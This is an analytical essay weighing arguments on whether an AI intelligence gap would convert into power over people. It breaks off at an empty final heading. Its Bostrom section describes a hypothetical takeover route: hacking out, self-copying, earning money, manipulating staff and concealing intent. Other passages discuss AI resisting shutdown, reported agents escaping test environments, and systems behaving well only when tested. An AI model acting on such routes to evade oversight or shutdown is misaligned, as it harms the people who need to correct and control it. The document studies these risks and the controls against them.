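# The intelligence gap between AI systems and humans, and whether it would turn into power

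## The argument in steps, and the terms it uses

The intelligence gap between AI systems and people is the difference in their general cognitive ability, meaning how well each can reason, plan, learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. For most of the history of computing, people were ahead in everything except narrow jobs such as arithmetic and, later, chess. The largest AI companies now aim to build systems that match a person at most mental work. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), this was far-fetched speculation ten years ago and is now a concrete goal for the coming decade. Whether a gap in the machines' favour would also give them power over people is a separate question, which people were asking before machines could do much.

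In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI, lists the passage under the idea that takeover could quickly follow machine intelligence. Turing's reasons support the claim that machines would become more able than people, but he gives no separate reason why greater ability would lead to control.

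In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described how such a gap could arise. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good was in favour of this, because he thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected that it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast was wrong,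 but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument relies on the machine's ability to design better machines and doesn't require it to learn faster than a person does.

### The four claims

The argument that people make today usually starts from learning. It consists of four claims:

1. Machines learn faster than people.
2. Because they learn faster, the gap in ability widens.
3. A wide gap gives the abler side power.
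4. That power works against people, or leaves them dependent.

Each of these steps can hold while the next one fails. Suppose a tax office installs a system to look for fraud. The system masters a new tax form in an afternoon, while an inspector needs a month. If a month is enough to learn all there is to know about the form, the inspector catches up and the gap doesn't widen. Suppose instead that there is always more to learn about fraud, and the system's lead over the staff in finding it keeps growing. The system still only sorts files into a queue. Inspectors decide which files to open and courts decide who pays, so the system's lead has given it no power. If the office then lets the system open audits and freeze accounts by itself, the system has power over taxpayers. But it may still use that power exactly as parliament intended, and the office could still go back to human inspectors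 next week, though it would miss some fraud. Things go wrong in the way the argument predicts only if the system starts freezing accounts to serve some aim of its own, or if the office has dismissed its inspectors and can no longer collect taxes without the system.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The total risk could be higher, because the same outcome could happen without the middle steps. For example, the tax office might replace its inspectors with a system that is cheaper but no better than they were, and it would still depend on that system.

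### Learning, power and dependence

The word "faster" hides two quantities. Learning speed is how much calendar time a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials it needs. If a learner needs N examples and gets through r of them a day, and k copies of it share everything they find without loss, then it reaches the level in

N / (k × r) days.

A machine that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can still learn the same thing ten times sooner if it runs as ten thousand copies, each working at a person's pace. It is far worse than the person in sample efficiency but far better in learning speed, so someone who reports only one of these numbers can make it look like either the worse or the better learner.

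This is pooled learning, in which many copies gather experience in parallel and share it. Genewein and colleagues count it among the advantages of digital systems, since identical copies can even directly share the adjustments that training makes to them. They caution that watching someone else's experience may not be enough to learn to make decisions. The formula also assumes that copies can gather experience in parallel. Ten thousand copies can play ten thousand games of chess at once, but they can't do the same with a country's economy because there is only one to watch.

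Adaptation is a change in behaviour to suit a new situation, whether or not the change lasts. A chatbot adapts when it follows an unfamiliar house style for one conversation. If the next conversation starts from scratch, the chatbot has learned nothing lasting, and such temporary changes cannot accumulate into an intelligence gap.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in a society even when others resist. Control is power over what another party does, including the power to stop or replace it. The tax office controls its system as long as it can switch the system off or buy another. A party is dependent when it needs something that another party supplies and can't easily get it elsewhere. A party can have control and be dependent at the same time. An office with the legal right to switch off its only means of collecting taxes has formal control, but would be very reluctant to use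 it.

Conversion is the step from an advantage in ability to an advantage in power. Turing's "therefore" is a conversion step, and most of the disagreement about the argument is about how reliable that step is.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of intelligence for comparing AI systems with humans. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions that could apply to both people and machines, found none that researchers widely accept, and proposed a seventh. Two older definitions matter most for the argument, because different parts of it rely on different ones.

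Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected the definitions that psychologists had given and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is a weighted sum,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

which runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. No procedure can compute K in general, and Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition rather than a usable test. They did not know what a human being would score, and wondered whether people would come out so very high next to some learning algorithms.

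The amount of computing an agent uses does not affect its measured intelligence. They point out that a rat with human problem-solving ability would not strike anyone as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Learning quickly does raise the measure, because an agent that takes a long time to work out its surroundings collects less reward in the meantime.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thought that measuring skill at tasks was the wrong way to go about it. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, and the system may still be helpless before anything they did not foresee. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring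 skills. In outline, a system's score on a task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience),

where generalisation difficulty stands for how much the test demands beyond what the training showed. Chollet averages this over a range of tasks and weights each task by how much it matters. To compare a person with a machine fairly, one picks tasks that both can learn and a level of skill that both can reach, makes sure that they start with similar knowledge, and sees which of them needed less experience. Time and energy are further kinds of efficiency that he mentions and leaves out of the formula.

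Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the scale for measuring intelligence. They want a single absolute measure that is independent of humans. Chollet thinks that the tasks people care about are the only range anyone can meaningfully test, and that human intelligence is the right reference point. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue in reply to him, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it.

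Chollet's definition suits the claim that machines learn faster, as long as "faster" refers to sample efficiency. The machine with ten thousand copies would score badly on his measure but still learn in less calendar time. Legg and Hutter's definition suits the claim that a gap gives power, because achieving one's goals in many environments is close to having power. The two may be too close, since on a loose reading an agent that achieves its goals in any environment, even when other people oppose it, already has power, and the claim about power becomes true by definition. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel is among those who object to defining intelligence as goal achievement.

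The formula itself does not imply that. Human society is one of infinitely many environments and a very complicated one, so it has very little weight in the sum. An agent could therefore score very high and still fail at politics.

The main risk in this argument is that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. The gap that widens as machines learn has to be in the same ability that is supposed to give them power. Evidence that machines pick up skills from little experience is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it does not show that they are good at achieving goals against opposition. Chen's definition at least makes such a change in meaning easier to notice, because it treats the ability to predict the future and the ability to benefit from the prediction as separate parts of intelligence.

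### Compared with whom

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". Genewein and colleagues use two levels. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and has to do it perhaps ten times as quickly. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and people with no limit on their tools could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task.

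The gap can therefore be wide, absent or reversed for the same machine, depending on whom it is compared with. The tax office's system may do much better than any single inspector but worse than the whole office, with its lawyers, informants and police contacts. Inspectors who use the system may do better than the system alone.

The natural comparison for claims about learning is between one AI system and one person, although it fits less well when copies of a system pool what they learn, because a machine with ten thousand copies is more like an organisation than a person. Claims about power require comparing the AI with whoever would resist it. This would probably be a government or a large firm using the best tools it has, including AI, and seldom a lone individual.

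But comparing machines with people who use AI credits those people with the machine's ability, which is fair only while they control the machine. If the inspectors use the system to keep up with it, they close the gap but also become more dependent on the system. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of superintelligence along these lines, in which a system qualifies once a large group of people can add virtually nothing to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it suggests that people would then be obsolete, even though people would still be needed to get results from the system that people find worthwhile.

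The choice of comparison also affects whether the gap grows. Genewein and colleagues hold that it widens as computing power increases. People gain something from faster computers, but AI systems gain disproportionately more because they can take in information faster, hold more of it in working memory, and run in more copies. This argument is based on the properties of software, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend. It also applies only to people who have faster computers. It is harder to tell whether the gap would grow for people who have the AI systems themselves, and these advantages don't settle the question.

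Opinion divides roughly three ways on whether an intelligence gap would turn into power. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that a much more capable party is likely to end up in control, since it could use skills such as strategy, social manipulation and hacking to get past anyone who resisted. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, lists all three skills. Others think that power comes mostly from legal authority, resources and the cooperation of other people, which the less capable party may hold instead. A third group expects people to hand over one task after another, without any contest, until they cannot manage without the systems that do them.

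## The case that a much more capable party ends up in control

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI systems. He usually makes the case by asking a question. On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, he asked how many examples people knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. "There are very few examples," he said, according to HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years*. He gave the exception of a baby, which can control its mother through instincts that evolved over millions of years. A year later, in an interview with Zhao (2025), he called this the only example.

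The answer to Hinton's question depends on which cases count. Less able parties hold control quite often if we include voters who choose a government, or shareholders who can sack a manager who knows the business far better than they do. Hinton has a much larger gap in mind. He said at a festival in Tenerife that machines may come to understand things that human brains can't, just as rats will never understand prime numbers (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). For gaps that large, nearly all the past cases are between species, such as humans and apes, and species differ in much besides intelligence.

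Hinton also has reasons that don't rely on past cases. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own towards a goal, would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control (Fortune (2025)). Hinton (2025) wrote in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* that people would not be able to turn such a system off because it would persuade them not to. In August 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments, he said that people could not expect to keep control by "outthinking them" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*).

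Hinton added, about cyberattacks, that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a 1% chance of escaping per attempt would have a 95% chance of escaping within 300 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody shuts the system down after the first failure, so repeated attempts help only a system that can keep trying after it fails.

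Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%, and at a conference in Toronto he said he "optimistically" believed it was below 15% (BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*). He thinks even a risk of that size is serious because people won't get a second chance if AI takes over (interview relayed in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*).

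### The mother and the baby

Hinton proposes that developers build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves, because a mother with her baby is "the only model we have" of the less intelligent party being in control (quoted in Dupré, *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*). A very capable system might be able to remove that caring by rewriting its own code. Magdaleno reports Hinton's reply that a mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

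Dupré objects that maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton imagines. Many mothers don't bond with their babies at once, and the bond often develops over time. But whether a mother's care is innate or learned matters little to Hinton's proposal, as long as the care is strong and lasts. A bigger problem is checking that a machine has this kind of care. Hinton expects it to get harder to tell what is going on inside these systems.

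A baby has some power over its mother, but it can't stop or replace her and it depends on her for everything. If people were in that position, they would have given up most of their control and all of their independence, and they would survive because the stronger party wished them well. The exception shows that a large gap in ability need not lead to harm and that a lot depends on what the more capable party wants, but it doesn't show that a weaker party can keep control by its own efforts.

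### From skills to resources

Hinton's remarks don't explain how software with no body, money or legal standing would come to control anything. Bostrom described one way this could happen in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered three skills besides strategy, social manipulation and hacking: inventing technology, earning money and improving one's own intelligence. Each can supply something the system lacks at the start, and a system that is very good at improving itself can acquire the other five skills.

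Suppose the tax office's fraud system had all these skills at a level far above any person's, and had an aim of its own. It could find a flaw in the office's network, copy itself to outside servers, and pay for them by writing software for remote clients. With the money it could also hire people to do physical work, and persuade any who grew suspicious to keep working. It could then design technology that no government has. As a good strategist, it would behave normally throughout, so that nobody resisted until resistance was hopeless. Its skills would bring it resources, which it could use to gain more skills and more resources.

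Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, by which he means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gets one depends on how quickly the leader is improving when it pulls ahead. Suppose two projects each double their research output every d months, and the second is L months behind the first. The leader's output is then

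2^(L/d)

times the follower's. If the follower is six months behind and output doubles once a year, the ratio is about 1.4, and a follower with more money or more allies could probably make up for that. If output doubles every month, the ratio is 64. This is why Bostrom thought that a transition lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project in charge, while a transition lasting decades would probably leave several.

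A company or government that controls its AI system could also hold such an advantage. The intelligence gap would then give some people power over others. Machines would hold that power only if nobody controlled the system.

Bostrom reasons from what these skills could achieve, not from an observed case. His route therefore depends on how far skill can make up for a lack of resources against an opponent that has plenty, is on guard and has its own AI systems.

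### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that skill can make up for large disadvantages. They treat intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses the example of the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who would probably beat you even if he started without one of his rooks. He would have to give up more pieces to make the game even against a weaker player.

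Yudkowsky and Soares also define what it means to be so far behind that you can't spot the other side's mistakes. Alice is *epistemically efficient* relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways her predictions are wrong. She is *instrumentally efficient* relative to him if he can't predict any of the ways she is failing to steer towards her goals. She may still make mistakes in both cases. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player would do better to ask what they have missed than to assume it's a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to treat a superintelligence the same way, and to assume that it has already thought of any clever trap they come up with.

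This is a good reply to plans that rely on the machine overlooking something obvious, but it is weaker as an argument that the machine must win. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that some handicap would make the game even, and with a larger one Carlsen would lose. With only a king, he couldn't beat anyone, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The chess example leaves open how large the AI system's handicap would be, and how much of it skill could make up for when the other side can also change the rules.

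Their other example is the stock market, whose prices are efficient relative to almost every trader. These prices are very good predictions, but they don't steer anything, and a government can still close the exchange. This suggests that skill at prediction does not bring power by itself. The case for control therefore depends mostly on skill at steering. Defining that skill raises the same circularity as Legg and Hutter's definition unless one measures it separately from success.

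### The argument from speed

People could also lose control to systems that aren't hostile or even especially clever. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace and colleagues at a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, starts from the distance that a car needs to stop. For a driver at speed v with a reaction time t and brakes that slow the car at a rate a, this distance is

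v × t + v² / (2a).

The first term is how far the car travels before the driver touches the brake. At 30 metres a second with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 45 metres, and better brakes don't shorten it.

People who oversee an institution need time to notice a problem, understand it and agree on what to do. Suppose a tax office's system freezes 2,000 accounts a day, and complaints take ten days to reach a manager who can stop it. If the system has a fault, it may have wrongly frozen 20,000 accounts by then. A system ten times as fast could have frozen 200,000. These errors would build up even though the off switch works and nobody tries to stop the manager from using it.

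The full argument has four steps. AI may cause very rapid change in technology and society. Faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Change could become so fast that people have almost no say in it. And a future that people don't choose will probably be bad for them. The argument could hold even if machines don't learn faster than people. It could be enough that they act faster, that new AI systems come out faster than comparable technologies did, that AI produces other technologies such as weapons faster, or that society changes faster as a result. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quote, worried about one such case, in which very capable agents follow so soon after the first serious warning signs that there is little time for the warnings to affect research or policy.

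One objection AI Impacts also lists is that AI would speed up the detection of problems and the response to them. This would probably make society safer, but if only machines can respond in time, people control events only as far as they control those machines. Another is that deliberate steering may never have mattered much for the survival of civilisation, in which case people have less to lose. That objection applies to the fourth step, not to the claim that people would lose control. A third is that the same reasoning would have supported alarm about many earlier technologies, and it's unclear that it identifies the dangerous ones. The argument is most convincing where someone can compare the two speeds directly, as with the frozen accounts, and least convincing when applied to the pace of history as a whole.

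### Why a capable system would want power

Except in the argument from speed, a gap in ability leads to a takeover only if the system does something to gain power. Few people expect developers to ask for that, so the argument usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal if it no longer exists. It also has a reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference. Similarly, a chess program protects its queen because nearly every plan for winning goes better with the queen on the board.

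The chess program also shows that software can pursue a goal without experiencing anything, so this premise doesn't require machines with an inner life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised Hinton for calling AI systems "beings", since in his view they only imitate the language of actual beings (Lichtenberg (2026), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Marcus may be right, but the premise doesn't depend on whether AI systems are beings.

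*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a more damaging objection. Even if power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Most people, for example, don't steal, even though stolen money would help them achieve more of what they want.

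The difference is easy to see as a sum. Suppose success at a goal is worth V to a system, and gaining power would raise its chance of success by Δ. Seeking power is worth it only if

Δ × V > C,

where C is everything the system would lose by trying. That includes the effort, the risk that people catch it and shut it down, and whatever weight it gives to the people it would harm. Instrumental convergence says that Δ is above zero for most goals. It doesn't say how large Δ is, and it says nothing about C.

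Both sides can use this. A system with a limited task, such as filing one tax return by Friday, gains very little from controlling a country, so Δ is tiny. Training may well produce systems with many limited aims like this and no open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Bostrom replies that even a limited goal can give a system reason to gather more resources, because it can always use them to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. But that reason is enough only if C is smaller than this slight gain. C depends partly on the intelligence gap, because people would be less likely to catch a much more capable system. As the gap grows, the risk of being caught deters the system less, until the main thing holding it back is how much it cares about people, which is the part of C that Hinton wants to raise.

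He doubts that companies will do it by default. They are racing to build the smartest system that can do the most things, and he expects the race to produce beings that "aren't nice" to people, much as competition between bands of our ancestors made humans loyal to their own group and cruel to others. Competition explains why developers might neglect the problem, but it is weaker evidence that their systems will want power, because developers compete for customers, who presumably don't want a product that takes over.

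### How often people give the gap as their reason

The intelligence gap is a less common reason for alarm than Hinton's prominence might suggest. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had said about AI risk, starting with transcripts of 463 episodes up to April 2025. The models turned each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and added premises the speaker had left unstated.

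In a revised version from September 2026, Truong and colleagues sort the arguments about human extinction and similar catastrophes by the mechanism behind them. These are the counts for the mechanisms closest to the arguments above:

| Mechanism | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 |
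| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | 9 |
| The intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |
| *Optimistic:* AI has no evolved drives, so no motive to threaten people | 6 | 5 |

The six chains about the intelligence gap make up about 5% of the 115 pessimistic ones. Arguments about speed and about the wrong goals are each more common. The speakers are podcast guests, so the counts don't measure opinion among researchers or the public. The categories also overlap, because the argument about misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human welfare) takes the same step from ability to power, ending with a "sufficiently capable" system overriding humanity. In the first version, about 96% of the chains had at least one unstated premise, and roughly half of all causal claims were unstated. Some speakers may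 leave out the step from ability to power because they find it obvious.

Truong and colleagues also paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the first point where their reasoning diverged. In the revised version, that point was a claim about cause and effect in 40% of cases, a forecast in 26%, and a value judgement in only 11%.

### Which premises are empirical

If most of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, evidence should be able to narrow it. At least five premises in this case are empirical:

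- **AI systems will far surpass people at strategy, persuasion, hacking, research and earning money.** Researchers can test each skill separately, ideally against people who have AI tools themselves.
- **Skill can make up for missing resources outside games.** The evidence here has to come from people, organisations and societies of unequal ability, where the gaps are mostly smaller than the one Hinton expects.
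- **One system or project will get far enough ahead of its rivals.** This depends on the lag between them and on how fast the leader improves, and people can track both.
- **Events will move faster than people can oversee them.** For any given system, this means comparing how much it does in an hour with how long people take to notice a fault and stop it.
- **Systems will seek resources or resist shutdown when nobody has asked them to.** Experimenters can look for this in present systems. The results may mislead if a system can tell that it is in a test and behaves well for that reason. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests.

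The claim that power is useful for many goals rests mostly on logic, and whether intelligence includes steering depends on how intelligence is defined. Whether people should accept being looked after like babies, if the alternative is worse, is a question of values.

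## The case that power comes from authority, resources and cooperation

The AI system Bostrom describes starts with skill and uses it to get everything else it needs. Critics think most of a person's power comes from other people, who can withhold it. A president's orders matter because soldiers, judges and banks act on them. They would probably still do so if the president were somewhat less intelligent, and they would ignore the same orders from a more intelligent stranger.

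The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel came to this view after someone questioned his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. He concedes that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids that result, but then the link to power is no longer true by definition and has to be shown. Patel doubts that the link is strong, and suspects that extreme power correlates with this kind of intelligence even less than with height. He gives no figures, but studies of ability and office among people can test his guess.

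The question is a bigger problem for Patel's loose definition than for Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives very little weight to success in a single society. One way to repair the loose definition is to give two agents the same money, office and allies and see which achieves more. Intelligence in that sense is separate from power. The claim that it leads to power then becomes a claim about how large a disadvantage in starting position a given lead in ability can make up for.

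### Why people obey

Patel thinks games give people the wrong intuitions about how intelligence leads to power. In Go, or in Diplomacy (a board game about alliances between European powers), players start out roughly equal and the better strategist tends to win. Outside games, in his view, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate the government that gives him his authority.

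A bank will freeze an account if the head of the tax office signs the order, but it will ignore the same order signed by a clerk who knows the tax code far better. When the head retires, the power to freeze accounts passes immediately to a successor, although nobody's ability has changed.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts separates two claims that people easily confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will tend to gain control, even if the other side starts with more of everything else. An AI takeover would require the second claim to be true, and Grace knows of no reason to believe it. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy also help, and AI systems may be short of all of them.

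A rough calculation illustrates the second claim. Suppose a system controls $1 million and the government it opposes can spend $1 trillion. The system would have to double its money about 20 times to catch up, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the government's budget stays the same, that takes about 20 years at one doubling a year, or 20 months at one doubling a month. Greater ability shortens the doubling time, but the government can lengthen it by freezing accounts and forbidding firms to trade with the system. The system would have to stay hidden, or be so useful that nobody wanted to stop it, until it had caught up.

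But winning people over is a mental skill, and a system could learn it. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines an AI with a great physicist's understanding of abstractions and Trump's feel for people. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he argues that companies currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at those has little to do with gaining power. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because sales, negotiation and political campaigning are economically valuable too.

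There is plenty of evidence for this reply in the case of people, who win authority by persuasion, as in elections, and buy it when they take over a company and replace its managers. For AI systems, the reply rests partly on evidence and partly on possibility. Experimenters can measure how well a chatbot changes minds, but the results don't show whether generals would take orders from it. In most countries, software also can't own property or hold office in its own name. It would need a person or a company to act for it, and they might keep the money for themselves.

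### Other people as an obstacle

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once heard an engineer at a leading AI company suggest that human-level AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama points out that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear that automation will take their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, Fukuyama writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

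The example supports only the weaker claim that a good plan isn't enough. Some cities have built water systems despite such opposition, usually because somebody worked out whom to compensate and whom to outvote, and an AI system could help with that. Fukuyama is also writing about economic growth, and supplying clean water to a whole city is unusually demanding because so many people have to go along with it. A system seeking power for itself could make do with fewer allies, and the water gangs might be easier for it to work with than the finance minister.

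In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that in stories of an AI takeover, only the humans meet with friction. He borrows the word from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the many things that get in the way of a plan, and says that the greatest source of it is other people. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone, and depended on informants, spies and officers who each told the next person up what he wanted to hear. People also get in the way of software. Uber and Lyft drivers worked out how the companies' algorithms set fares and colluded to trigger price surges.

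The drivers are better evidence than Putin because they outwitted an actual automated manager, though one far less capable than the systems that worry Hinton. Putin had bad information, a problem an AI system might avoid by checking reports against one another. But his case does fit Patel's view of authority, because he badly misjudged the war and kept his office. Four years later, Patel's questioner still listed him among powerful men. Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios.

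### Keeping capability from turning into power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread. They describe the essay as a statement of a worldview and don't try to answer every objection. They want to drop the word "intelligence" from the discussion and focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more of this power, because of their knowledge and tools.

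They then split the fear of AI into two causal steps:

capability → power → loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so anyone who wants to prevent a loss of control has to either keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power or make sure that powerful systems have good aims. People who worry about superintelligence mostly try to ensure good aims, because they assume that a capable enough system will become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to limit the power that capable systems get, and are sceptical that anyone can guarantee good aims.

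Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its job requires, so the tax office's system could flag a file for fraud without credentials to freeze an account. If it does need those credentials, a circuit breaker can halt it after, say, 50 freezes until someone has reviewed them. With that limit, the fault that froze 20,000 accounts would have frozen only 50. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because the approvals either become a formality or put the business at a disadvantage to competitors that skip them.

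Least privilege works only while people have reasons to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to provide those reasons, since poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had the strongest safety culture and did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was about to close. But car crashes make the news, whereas a firm may see its AI system's slowly growing influence as a success. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an account of power.

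*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. These limits include passwords, network barriers, and laws about who may sign a contract or command the police. A very capable system may get past passwords and network barriers by hacking, as the agents Hinton was responding to did when they broke out of test environments. Breaking out didn't give them any legal authority, and greater hacking skill wouldn't either unless people started to treat their instructions as binding.

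Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them, except where speed decides the outcome. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, and that people are already close to the best performance possible.

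The condition about self-interest makes the prediction about persuasion hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to an experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. The condition also makes the prediction less relevant to power, because people often hand over authority believing it is good for them. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI system's easiest route to power may be to do exactly what people want until they willingly give it more decisions and resources. A manager who gives more work to a system that does it well isn't acting against her own interests, at least at first.

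### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, disputes a different part of the case for control in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal, not the goal itself. Animals evolved an instinct to survive, and intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors in the struggle for dominance, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems haven't evolved this way and don't need an instinct for survival or dominance. Zador and LeCun give the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in close groups with no clear hierarchy. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

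LeCun still held this view in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he told a conference in India that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", and that of course nobody will do that. He has compared future AI to a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job.

The elephants are decent evidence that a species can be intelligent without a general drive to dominate, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive. One commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of a householder who poisons the ants in the kitchen. Hardly anyone has an instinct to kill ants, and most people would rather not bother. "Hardwire" is also a poor fit for modern AI systems, because developers train them on examples and rewards rather than writing their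 goals in by hand. A tendency to gather resources could therefore appear without anyone choosing it. This reply, too, describes only what could happen, and finding out how often it does happen would take experiments on actual systems.

The LessWrong post also objects that dictators often start out as members of staff. Stalin, for example, rose through the post of general secretary of the Communist Party, which other leading Bolsheviks regarded as administrative drudgery. He used its control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. His career supports Patel's view, since his power came from an office and the loyalty that went with it, but it gives little support to LeCun's comparison.

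### Power for the people who own AI

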